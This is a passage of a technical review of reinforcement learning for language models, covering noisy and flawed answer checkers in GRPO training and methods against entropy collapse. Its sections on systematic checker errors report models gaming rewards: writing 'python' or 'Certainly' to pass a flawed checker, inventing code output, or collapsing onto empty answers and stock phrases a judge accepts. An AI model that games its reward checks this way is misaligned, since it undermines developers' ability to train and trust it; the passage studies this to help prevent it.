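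Drawing more answers before choosing which to label can improve coverage. In the version of Asghari and colleagues' algorithm that selects uncertain comparisons, the policy draws 16 answers to each prompt. An answer with probability 0.001 appears among them 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary pair. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes another approach, which adds a UCB-style bonus for answers whose rewards are uncertain. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, the amount of data needed without a bonus can grow exponentially with 1/β, much like the waiting times in the table above.

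Answers from a different model can't simply replace the policy's own. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a 26.8% win rate, compared with 22.4% for one trained on answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining both sets of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a separate health benchmark unchanged, at about 0.30. The same model labelled the training data and judged the wins, so part of the higher win rate may reflect features that this model tends to rate highly. Labelling some of the reference model's answers in every round would target the abandoned answers more directly, since the reference model still produces them at their original rates.

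## Reinforcement learning with unreliable answer checkers

Developers who train with unit tests or answer keys have no reward model to retrain, but their checkers make mistakes too. Unit tests can miss a bug, and a program that compares final answers may reject "1/2" because the key has "0.5". If these errors are random, training usually still moves towards correct answers, though more slowly. If they depend on something the model can learn to write, the model can end up giving wrong answers that pass the check.

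### Random errors and the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a bandit in which each arm is a kind of answer to one prompt, such as a particular method of solving a problem. They assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Two numbers then describe the checker: its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference, known as Youden's index, is

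J = TPR − FPR.

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0.

Let p be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are wrong. The average reward is q = TPR − J·p, and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a very large group, these are the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to normalise the rewards, so the average advantages are

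correct answers: J·p/σ

wrong answers: −J·(1 − p)/σ.

The difference between them is J/σ. On average, an update therefore changes the log odds of a wrong answer by −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ. A small change in the log odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

change in p per step = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and p tends to 0.
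- If J is 0, the average update is zero and p changes only through sampling noise.
- If J is below 0, training makes wrong answers more common and p tends to 1.

With J = 0.5, p ends at 0 as it would with a perfect checker, so Rad and colleagues say that noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The exception is a prompt that the model never answers correctly, for which p is exactly 1 and the equation gives no change with any checker.

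### How much slower a noisy checker is

According to Rad and colleagues, a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but their equation gives that ratio only near p = 0.5. Once only 1% of answers are wrong, the checker in the example reduces p about nine times more slowly than a perfect one. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as wrong answers disappear, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining advantages. With the noisy checker, random rejections of correct answers keep σ near 0.46, so the advantages don't grow in this way.

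However, the ninefold figure assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is never below 0.33 unless all eight rewards are equal, which limits the boost. If we average the advantages over all possible groups of eight, the noisy checker is between 2 and 2.7 times slower as p falls from 0.5 to 0. The rule of thumb is therefore fairly accurate for ordinary GRPO.

A KL penalty removes the guarantee of the same end point. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles at an intermediate value that depends on J. The formula for binary scores gives a sense of the size of this effect. In the earlier example, a β of 0.23 took a model from 10% correct answers to 90%. With J = 0.5, the average rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by only 0.5, and the same β takes the model to 49%, however long it trains. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers.)

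### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They treated the unit test results as correct, then flipped them at random, independently for each answer. Each run used 10,239 problems, groups of eight answers, no KL penalty and 1,410 steps. The table gives the average first-attempt accuracy over five runs on 594 other problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was 12.8%.

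| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose clearly when J was positive, barely changed when it was 0 and collapsed when it was negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy checkers would eventually have matched the perfect one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on this.

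The collapse was also much faster than the equation predicts. With J = −0.1, the initial push towards wrong answers should have been less than a tenth as strong as the perfect checker's push towards correct ones, yet the model lost 12.6 points, while the model trained with the perfect checker gained 8. One possible reason is that the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit. If answers grew longer as the model got worse, this would have added false negatives and pushed J further below zero.

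The two runs with J = 0.3 also differed. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result that p eventually falls like 1/t² without false negatives and like 1/t with them. By that result, the checker that never rejects a correct answer should do better, but it did worse in the experiment. The start of training is more relevant. When 87% of answers are wrong, the push in the equation is 2.3 times as strong for the checker with only false negatives, because it rewards few answers and σ is small. With groups of eight, this advantage shrinks to about 25%, so the equation explains the direction of the difference but probably not all of it.

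### Why the most probable correct answer wins

So far the equation has treated all correct answers alike. When Rad and colleagues split them into kinds, they found that if J is positive, the kind of correct answer that was most probable at the start eventually displaces all the others. This preference lock-in happens in their equations even without sampling noise.

As in the policy-gradient bandit, this depends on the update rule. All correct kinds have the same average advantage, which we can call A, and the softmax gradient moves each kind's logit in proportion to that kind's own probability. With the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, in one step

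- the first logit rises by 0.3·η·A
- the second logit rises by 0.2·η·A
- the log of their ratio rises by 0.1·η·A.

The gap between the two probabilities then grows, so the next step widens the ratio further. Under the exact natural gradient, both logits rise by η·A, and the ratio stays at 3 to 2. Rad and colleagues note in a footnote that under this rule only sampling noise changes the shares. (That noise can be serious, since the sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate.)

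Their Appendix I solves the softmax case exactly. If y is the first kind's share of the correct answers, then

(2y − 1)² / (y(1 − y)) = G · e^τ,

where G is the value of the left-hand side at the start and τ is a clock that advances by η·(J/σ)·p(1 − p) per step. Combining this with the equation for p gives the split at each stage of training. The table assumes two correct kinds and one wrong kind, with half of the answers wrong at the start.

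| Share of wrong answers | Natural gradient, from 60:40 | Softmax gradient, from 60:40 | Softmax gradient, from 51:49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60:40 | 60:40 | 51:49 |
| 10% | 60:40 | 69:31 | 52:48 |
| 1% | 60:40 | 83:17 | 55:45 |
| 0.1% | 60:40 | 93:7 | 60:40 |
| 0.01% | 60:40 | 97:3 | 69:31 |

The figure for 1% matches the 83:17 ratio in the discussion of policy gradients. Late in training, a hundredfold fall in wrong answers reduces the losing kind's share about tenfold, which matches the growth rates in the appendix. A near-tie takes much longer to resolve because, with K almost equal correct kinds, the differences between them initially grow only like e^(τ/K). The leading kind may therefore still be far from a 100% share when a real run ends.

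J affects only how fast the split between common and rare correct answers changes. A noisy checker takes longer to bring wrong answers down to 1%, but the split at that point is the same for every positive J. The common kind gains on the rare one only through comparisons with wrong answers. If wrong answers disappear completely, the split stops changing because every correct answer then has an average advantage of zero.

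With more than two kinds of correct answer, a kind gains share only while its share of the correct answers exceeds the sum of the squares of all the correct kinds' shares. If the shares are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, that sum is 0.345, so the second kind grows slightly at first. As the first kind's lead widens, the sum rises above the second kind's share, and the second kind starts to shrink. Among wrong answers, training reduces the most common one fastest, so their shares even out. When J is negative, correct and wrong answers switch roles, and the policy converges on the wrong answer that was most common at the start (error lock-in).

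Diversity also slows learning in this model. If the probability is spread evenly over ten correct and a hundred wrong kinds, p falls about one eighteenth as fast as it would with one of each, because each logit moves in proportion to a much smaller probability.

An exact tie stays tied in these equations, but the tie is unstable, and sampling breaks it. This explains why the simulated policy of Lochab and colleagues collapsed onto an arbitrary answer from a uniform start. The coding experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't test the winner-take-all result. The derivation also ignores the parameters that a language model's answers share, so determining how strong the effect is requires measuring diversity in real training runs.

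### Errors that depend on the answer

The argument that noise changes only the speed of learning assumes that errors are random. A systematic error depends on the content of the prompt or the answer, so the checker gives the same kind of answer the same wrong verdict each time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the true answer.

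The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, each trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using groups of four answers. In some runs, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formula marker. In others, it accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, or any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on new sums.

| Error in the checker | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 |
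|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
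| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. For OLMo, random rejections were more harmful than random acceptances at the same J. The coding experiment showed the reverse, so neither type of random error is always worse.

Systematic acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a tolerance or answers containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose at first and then levelled off well below the clean run. These plateaus are less impressive than they look, because Qwen's pass@1 before training was 20.6% at a sampling temperature of 1 but 53.3% at 0.6. When the checker accepted answers containing the word "python", training destroyed almost all of the model's ability to do the sums.

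J can't predict this collapse. A checker that never rejects a correct answer has a true-positive rate of 1, so J is 1 minus the false-positive rate and can't be negative. When the model puts the word in every answer, J reaches 0, and the equation predicts that learning stops rather than reverses. The equation fails because it assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, while this checker accepts a wrong answer exactly when it contains the word.

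The result is easier to understand as a bandit problem whose arms are the behaviours the model can choose. Early in training, working through a sum earns a reward in about 20% of attempts, while writing "python" earns one every time, so switching to "python" increases the reward the model receives. Rewarding "python" is a fixed reward error, as in the earlier cases, and the policy-gradient theorems guarantee convergence to an arm of this kind.

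### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

The two words had different effects because the models learned a whole style of answer along with each word. When the models began answers with "Certainly", they still worked through the arithmetic properly, but after learning to write "python", they produced code that they couldn't run and then made up its output.

To predict such effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the answers that contain it. A positive value means that these answers are correct more often than others. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

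| Trigger phrase | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by", a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, led to collapse. The phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering it. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it dropped out as the model learned to do the sums. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct answers and produced plateaus. Each phrase had only one run, so the boundary between these outcomes is uncertain.

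The starting frequency also explains why the same checker can harm one model but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's flaw had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted approximate answers, this model collapsed at most tolerances, whereas the other two only plateaued.

A checker with a lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided error probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

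Training went better when the flaw was less reliable. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned to use the word, and training was almost normal. This fits the bandit picture, because a word that works half the time yields less reward on average than doing the arithmetic once the model gets more than half of the sums right.

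Systematic rejections are less dangerous because the model can often find another correct answer that passes. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector fail. Both then improved at arithmetic. Training had favored correct answers that passed the checker, even though the models rarely gave such answers at the start. If a checker rejects every possible answer to a type of problem, the model learns nothing from that type.

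Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

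### The pattern across other studies

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and similarly concluded that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and repeat it.

Most checkers would look usable if judged only by their measured error rates. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones (J = 0.90). A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J = 0.50). If these errors were random, the second checker would roughly double the training time.

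Language models used as checkers often have flaws that a policy can exploit. In one study in the review, the judge accepted openings typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. These runs locked in the error within about 170 steps, while the other five avoided it. Chance early in training therefore matters even when the judge's flaw stays the same, because a policy must sample an output that exploits the flaw before training can reinforce it.

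Errors that a policy can't exploit did less harm. Incomplete tests for a set of short programming problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on other problems, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Replacing 10% of the answer key with the model's own wrong answers reduced average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it reduced accuracy by 9.8 points.

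Random errors can also be harmful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. Another study used a KL penalty and a fixed training length, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The theory predicts some of this loss when there is a penalty. However, the study also left out GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

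Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that clipping amplifies the model's existing habits, which would be preference lock-in that happens to help. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. A good result on this benchmark with a poor checker is therefore weak evidence that the checker is good enough.

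### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the updates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the checker's reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − FPR) / J.

For the checker with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. A correct answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as with a perfect checker. But when J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very large and the updates erratic.

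Applying this correction to the rewards in GRPO has no effect. The correction shifts all the rewards by one constant and rescales them by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected value in place of the normalised advantage.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.5, or −J, for wrong ones. The policy learns only by moving away from wrong answers, but the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect checker. Neither correction prevents winner-take-all, because the update for a perfect checker also favours the most probable correct answer.

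To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 12 of 60 sampled rejections. That suggests 120 wrongly rejected answers and a false-negative rate of 120/520, or 23%, if all the accepted answers are correct.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a separate study with answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

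According to the review, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit, but a calculation suggests that the backward correction wouldn't help. Suppose a checker accepts every answer containing "python", and 5% of the model's wrong answers contain that word. With a false positive rate of 0.05 and no false negatives, the correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones about −0.05. Answers containing "python" still get full reward because the correction uses only the average error rate, not which answers cause the errors.

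Fixing the judge's specific flaw works better. Training the judge further on outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses, across the runs that had collapsed onto empty answers and similar runs on a second dataset. But a new search still found short outputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

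## Falling entropy in reasoning training, and schedules that delay or reverse it

Policies narrow during reasoning training even when the checker makes no mistakes. Entropy usually drops within the first few dozen updates, and accuracy then improves more slowly. Several groups have changed the training schedule to keep entropy up, and their experiments come closest to a direct test of whether sharpening too fast locks in early preferences. Accuracy improved in most of them, but it is harder to tell whether preventing lock-in was the reason, because the changes also affect how much the model learns from each batch.

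### A quick fall, then slower gains

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) used a version of GRPO to train language models to answer questions by writing database queries. In a run with a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, and no KL penalty, average token entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps. It then stayed low, and accuracy levelled off. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy started near 0.25, fell steeply for about 50 steps and then approached zero, whether they used each batch of answers for one update or for eight.

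Suppose that at some position in an answer, the model picks one token with probability 90% and another with 10%. Rewarding the rare token raises entropy nine times as much as rewarding the common one lowers it, but the model samples the common token nine times as often. If both have the same advantage, the effects cancel on average (for small steps). Entropy falls on average only if the common token has the higher advantage. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) expresses this relationship as a covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. A capable model's most likely tokens are usually the better ones, so part of the fall in entropy is a normal result of learning.

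Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs in which nobody intervened on entropy:

reward = c − a·exp(entropy),

where a and c are constants for a given model and dataset. On this curve, reward can't rise above c − a, its value at zero entropy. If the Gemma run followed such a curve, the fall from 0.40 to 0.10 would already have used up 79% of the improvement available before entropy reached zero. That fits the slowdown, but it doesn't show that low entropy causes it. Entropy and reward both change as training goes on, and a model that has learned most of what it can learn would also have low entropy and slow gains.

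### Which answers survive

A better sign of lock-in is that the model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. GRPO raised its average accuracy on the 2024 problems from 7.9% to 17.1%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 24 problems from 2024 and 22 from 2025, while the trained model solved 22 and 19.

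Preference lock-in would produce this result, but the measure is weak. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A policy that spreads out its final answers therefore has an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Results with fewer attempts are more informative.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage. It raised the accuracy of Kakkar and colleagues' larger model (31 billion parameters) from 71.2% to 73.7% when the model gave its most likely answer, and its pass@16 from 76.9% to 77.2%. The model became more reliable on questions it could already solve but learned to solve very few new ones. Supervised training on worked solutions, including some for questions the model had failed all 16 times, raised pass@16 to 81.3%. Reinforcement learning after that kept the gain, with a pass@16 of 81.9%.

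*Echo Chamber*, a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, tracked the format of models' answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers had pretrained the models on known mixtures of mathematics data, so they could trace each format to its source. One format from pretraining came to dominate during reinforcement learning. This may be lock-in, but a format can also become dominant because it produces more correct answers.

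Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, attribute the narrowing to two biases. In their model, a developer samples answers from the starting policy and gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones. All other answers get 0, including correct ones that the developer didn't sample. The policy then moves to the KL-penalised optimum for these rewards.

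Selection bias arises because a probable answer is more likely to be in the sample. Suppose one correct answer has probability 10%, another has 0.1%, and the developer draws 64 answers. The common answer is almost certain to appear, but the rare one has only a 6% chance. If the rare answer is not drawn and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the common answer rise from 100 to 1 to about 2.2 million to 1.

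The other bias, which the paper calls reinforcement bias, is that an answer's gain is proportional to its starting probability. If the sample contains both answers, training might raise the common one from 10% to 50% and the rare one from 0.1% to 0.5%. The common answer is still 100 times as likely as the rare one, so a proportional gain doesn't concentrate the policy on fewer correct answers, although the paper presents it as a cause of the collapse. The concentration comes from selection, which GRPO repeats at every step with a policy that already favours what it found earlier. The winner-take-all effect of the softmax gradient adds to this.

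Gai and colleagues' remedy subtracts γ times the logarithm of each correct answer's starting probability from that answer's reward, which gives rare correct answers a bonus. At the optimum, the odds between two correct answers are their starting odds raised to the power 1 − γ/β. With γ = β/2, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, and with γ = β the answers become equally likely. If γ is larger than β, the initially rarer answer becomes the more likely one. The bonus can't help a correct answer that never appears in the sample. The version they tested also adds a log-probability term to the reward of wrong answers, so rarer wrong answers get lower rewards.

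In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this remedy improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO, by up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. The paper also states a theorem that the remedy can match or beat an ordinary entropy bonus in both accuracy and diversity. (The printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way under the paper's own definition, which looks like a slip.)

An ordinary entropy bonus, which favours rare answers whether or not they are correct, helped on Countdown and hurt on MATH500. Penalising entropy had the opposite effects. Gai and colleagues attribute this to the number of distinct correct solutions. Countdown problems, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, usually have many. When a problem has few, extra diversity mostly adds mistakes.

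### A KL penalty that fades out

Kakkar and colleagues compared their Gemma E4B run without a penalty with one that set the penalty weight β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. With this schedule, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of 0.10. Accuracy was 2.09 points higher for the most likely answer (32 of the 1,534 test questions) and 1.96 points higher for a majority vote over 16 samples. Reinforcement learning with the schedule gained 3.33 points, so without it the gain would have been about 1.2.

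The penalty was too weak to set a useful limit on sharpness. A correct query earned 2 points more than an otherwise identical wrong one, so at the optimum for β = 0.005, its odds relative to the wrong one would rise by a factor of e^400. (GRPO's normalisation changes the exponent but not the conclusion.) If the schedule caused the difference, it must have done so by changing the path of training. A weak penalty may mainly affect the balance between equally correct answers, because no difference in reward counteracts it there. In Dymetman's small example, too, starting with a larger β substantially reduced the collapse onto a single answer.

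Accuracy kept improving past step 100, after the penalty had disappeared, so the early penalty seems to have had a lasting benefit. But the schedule only slowed the loss of entropy. With the larger model, entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08.

The comparison also leaves out a constant β of 0.005, so it can't show whether the difference comes from fading the penalty or just from having one. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs, and a difference of 32 questions could be partly due to chance in training.

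### Cooling within each answer

In *LET IT CALM*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sample the first tokens of each answer at a temperature above 1 and later ones at a lower temperature, a method they call Exploratory Annealed Decoding. The idea is that early tokens determine the approach and later ones fill in the details. In a test with a reasoning model, majority votes were more accurate when the answers branched off from each other early rather than late.

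The paper supports this by arguing from information theory that uncertainty must fall as an answer gets longer. This isn't true in general, since if answers always open with the same phrase, uncertainty is higher after it. But uncertainty did fall on average in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to exam questions.

By default, the temperature at token t is

2.2 − exp(t/d),

down to a minimum of 0.1 for the smaller models and 0.8 for the largest. The constant d starts at 25 and rises by 5 with each training step, because answers tend to get longer during training. The formula implies the following schedule if we ignore the first few tokens, which the method samples at a temperature of 1:

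| Training step | Temperature drops below 1 after | Reaches 0.1 (smaller models) | Reaches 0.8 (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 tokens | 19 tokens | 8 tokens |
| 100 | 96 tokens | 390 tokens | 177 tokens |
| 300 | 278 tokens | 1,131 tokens | 513 tokens |

Answers could run to 3,072 tokens, so at the start of training the smaller models wrote nearly all of a long answer almost deterministically. Their sampling became more random as training went on. The method therefore lowers the temperature within an answer but raises it over the course of training. The main comparison was with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, none of which is close to 0.1, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

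Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their method gave a higher pass@16 than the fixed temperatures for most of training, and entropy sometimes rose in the middle of a run instead of falling throughout. The advantage shrank when all the methods drew 16 answers per prompt. They estimated uncertainty by resampling test answers, which doesn't account for differences between training runs.

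Some of the benefit probably comes from better samples rather than from preserving exploration. When Yang and colleagues applied the temperature schedule to Qwen models without further training, majority votes also became more accurate in most cases.

Changing the sampling temperature also creates a mismatch, because training updates one distribution with answers drawn from another. Without a correction, the gains faded over time. Importance weights correct the mismatch by reducing the influence of answers that the altered sampling produces too often. With them, the worst of 16 answers stayed better than under fixed temperatures. However, the uncorrected method improved pass@16 more consistently across models, which suggests that some of the extra exploration comes from the mismatch itself.

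### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues try to hold entropy steady directly. For each sampled token, they estimate whether its update will raise or lower entropy. They multiply the updates that raise it by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, and choose λ for each batch so that the estimated effects cancel. For example, if the falls add up to 3 and the rises to 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5 (3 × 0.5 and 1 × 1.5).

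They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that their method outperformed GRPO, an entropy bonus, looser clipping, and two methods from Cui and colleagues that restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. It also kept entropy steadier than these alternatives.

Their estimate of each token's effect on entropy is rough because it multiplies the effect by (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, which gives rare tokens too much weight. In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, if each token has its own logit, rewarding the rare token should raise entropy nine times as much as rewarding the common one lowers it. The estimate puts the ratio at 729. Cancelling the estimated effects therefore doesn't guarantee constant entropy.

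The two methods also differ in step size. The balanced method makes one update per batch with a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, while the GRPO baseline makes eight with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the baseline's learning rates add up to 2.8 times as much per batch. A policy that moves less would normally also narrow less, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, since GRPO lost entropy almost as quickly with one update per batch as with eight.

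Even a perfect balance would not necessarily prevent preference lock-in. A model could keep its average token entropy constant by varying its wording while abandoning all but one way of solving a problem. Removing wrong answers also lowers entropy, so a method that cancels every fall in entropy has to add uncertainty elsewhere.

### Extra training on hotter correct answers

Wang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature alone doesn't prevent entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at several temperatures, and entropy fell steadily at all of them. Among answers sampled at a high temperature, extra training on the correct ones raised entropy, while extra training on the wrong ones made it fall faster. One likely reason is that a higher temperature produces more rare tokens, and rewarding rare tokens spreads the policy out while penalising them sharpens it.

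Suppose a policy gives two correct answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 1.2, it samples them with probabilities of 86.2% and 13.8%. If the learner gives both the same reward but computes the updates as if it had sampled at a temperature of 1, the rare answer's logit rises by 0.038η on average and the common one's falls by the same amount, which pushes the two answers towards equal probability. With correct importance weights, both average changes would be zero. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of these weights, and entropy fell again with both.

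Their method, SCOPE-RL, adds about 64 correct answers to each ordinary batch of 4,096. It samples them at a temperature of

1 + target entropy − current entropy,

but never below 0.8 or above 1.2. Below the target, the extra answers come from hotter sampling and raise entropy, and above it they come from cooler sampling and lower it. The default target is 0.5.

The table compares the method with GRPO. Accuracy is measured on one answer per question and averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen models and twelve benchmarks of several kinds for Llama. Pass@32 is averaged over five mathematics competitions.

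| Model | Runs for accuracy | Accuracy, GRPO → SCOPE-RL | Pass@32, GRPO → SCOPE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 51.6% → 54.8% | 36.8% → 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 47.7% → 49.8% | 35.8% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 67.8% → 69.7% | 68.3% → 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 31.3% → 33.2% | 27.7% → 32.3% |

The Llama result is the most reliable because it averages three runs, with the same total number of sampled answers for each method. SCOPE-RL had the higher mean on all twelve benchmarks, although on some the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

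More randomness alone doesn't explain these gains. With a strong entropy bonus, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 47.2%, and with the loosest clipping 46.7%, both well below plain GRPO. SCOPE-RL also made progress on difficult training prompts. Under GRPO, the share of prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong hardly changed over four epochs, from 41.1% to 39.8%. Under SCOPE-RL it fell from 42.3% to 31.8%. (The paper's three categories for that last epoch add up to 101%, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

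These results also don't follow Cui and colleagues' curve, since accuracy and entropy rose together. Entropy was about 0.24 at the start of the GRPO run, so a target of 0.5 makes the policy considerably more random than the starting model. The method therefore evens out the starting preferences rather than just preserving them. The single-answer tests used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which removes most of this randomness, so they don't measure how much it would reduce accuracy for a user who samples at a temperature of 1.

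Targets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave accuracies of 53.0%, 54.8%, 53.5% and 53.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of exploration is best. The evidence for an optimum is weak because each target had only one run, but all four targets did better than GRPO.

SCOPE-RL may outperform GRPO partly because it has more usable data, since only prompts with both correct and wrong answers give GRPO a signal. By the fourth epoch, these made up 42.7% of prompts under SCOPE-RL and 37.8% under GRPO. Having 13% more prompts to learn from would help even if GRPO had not locked in any preference. A GRPO run could control for this by drawing additional prompts until it had as many with both kinds of answer as SCOPE-RL.

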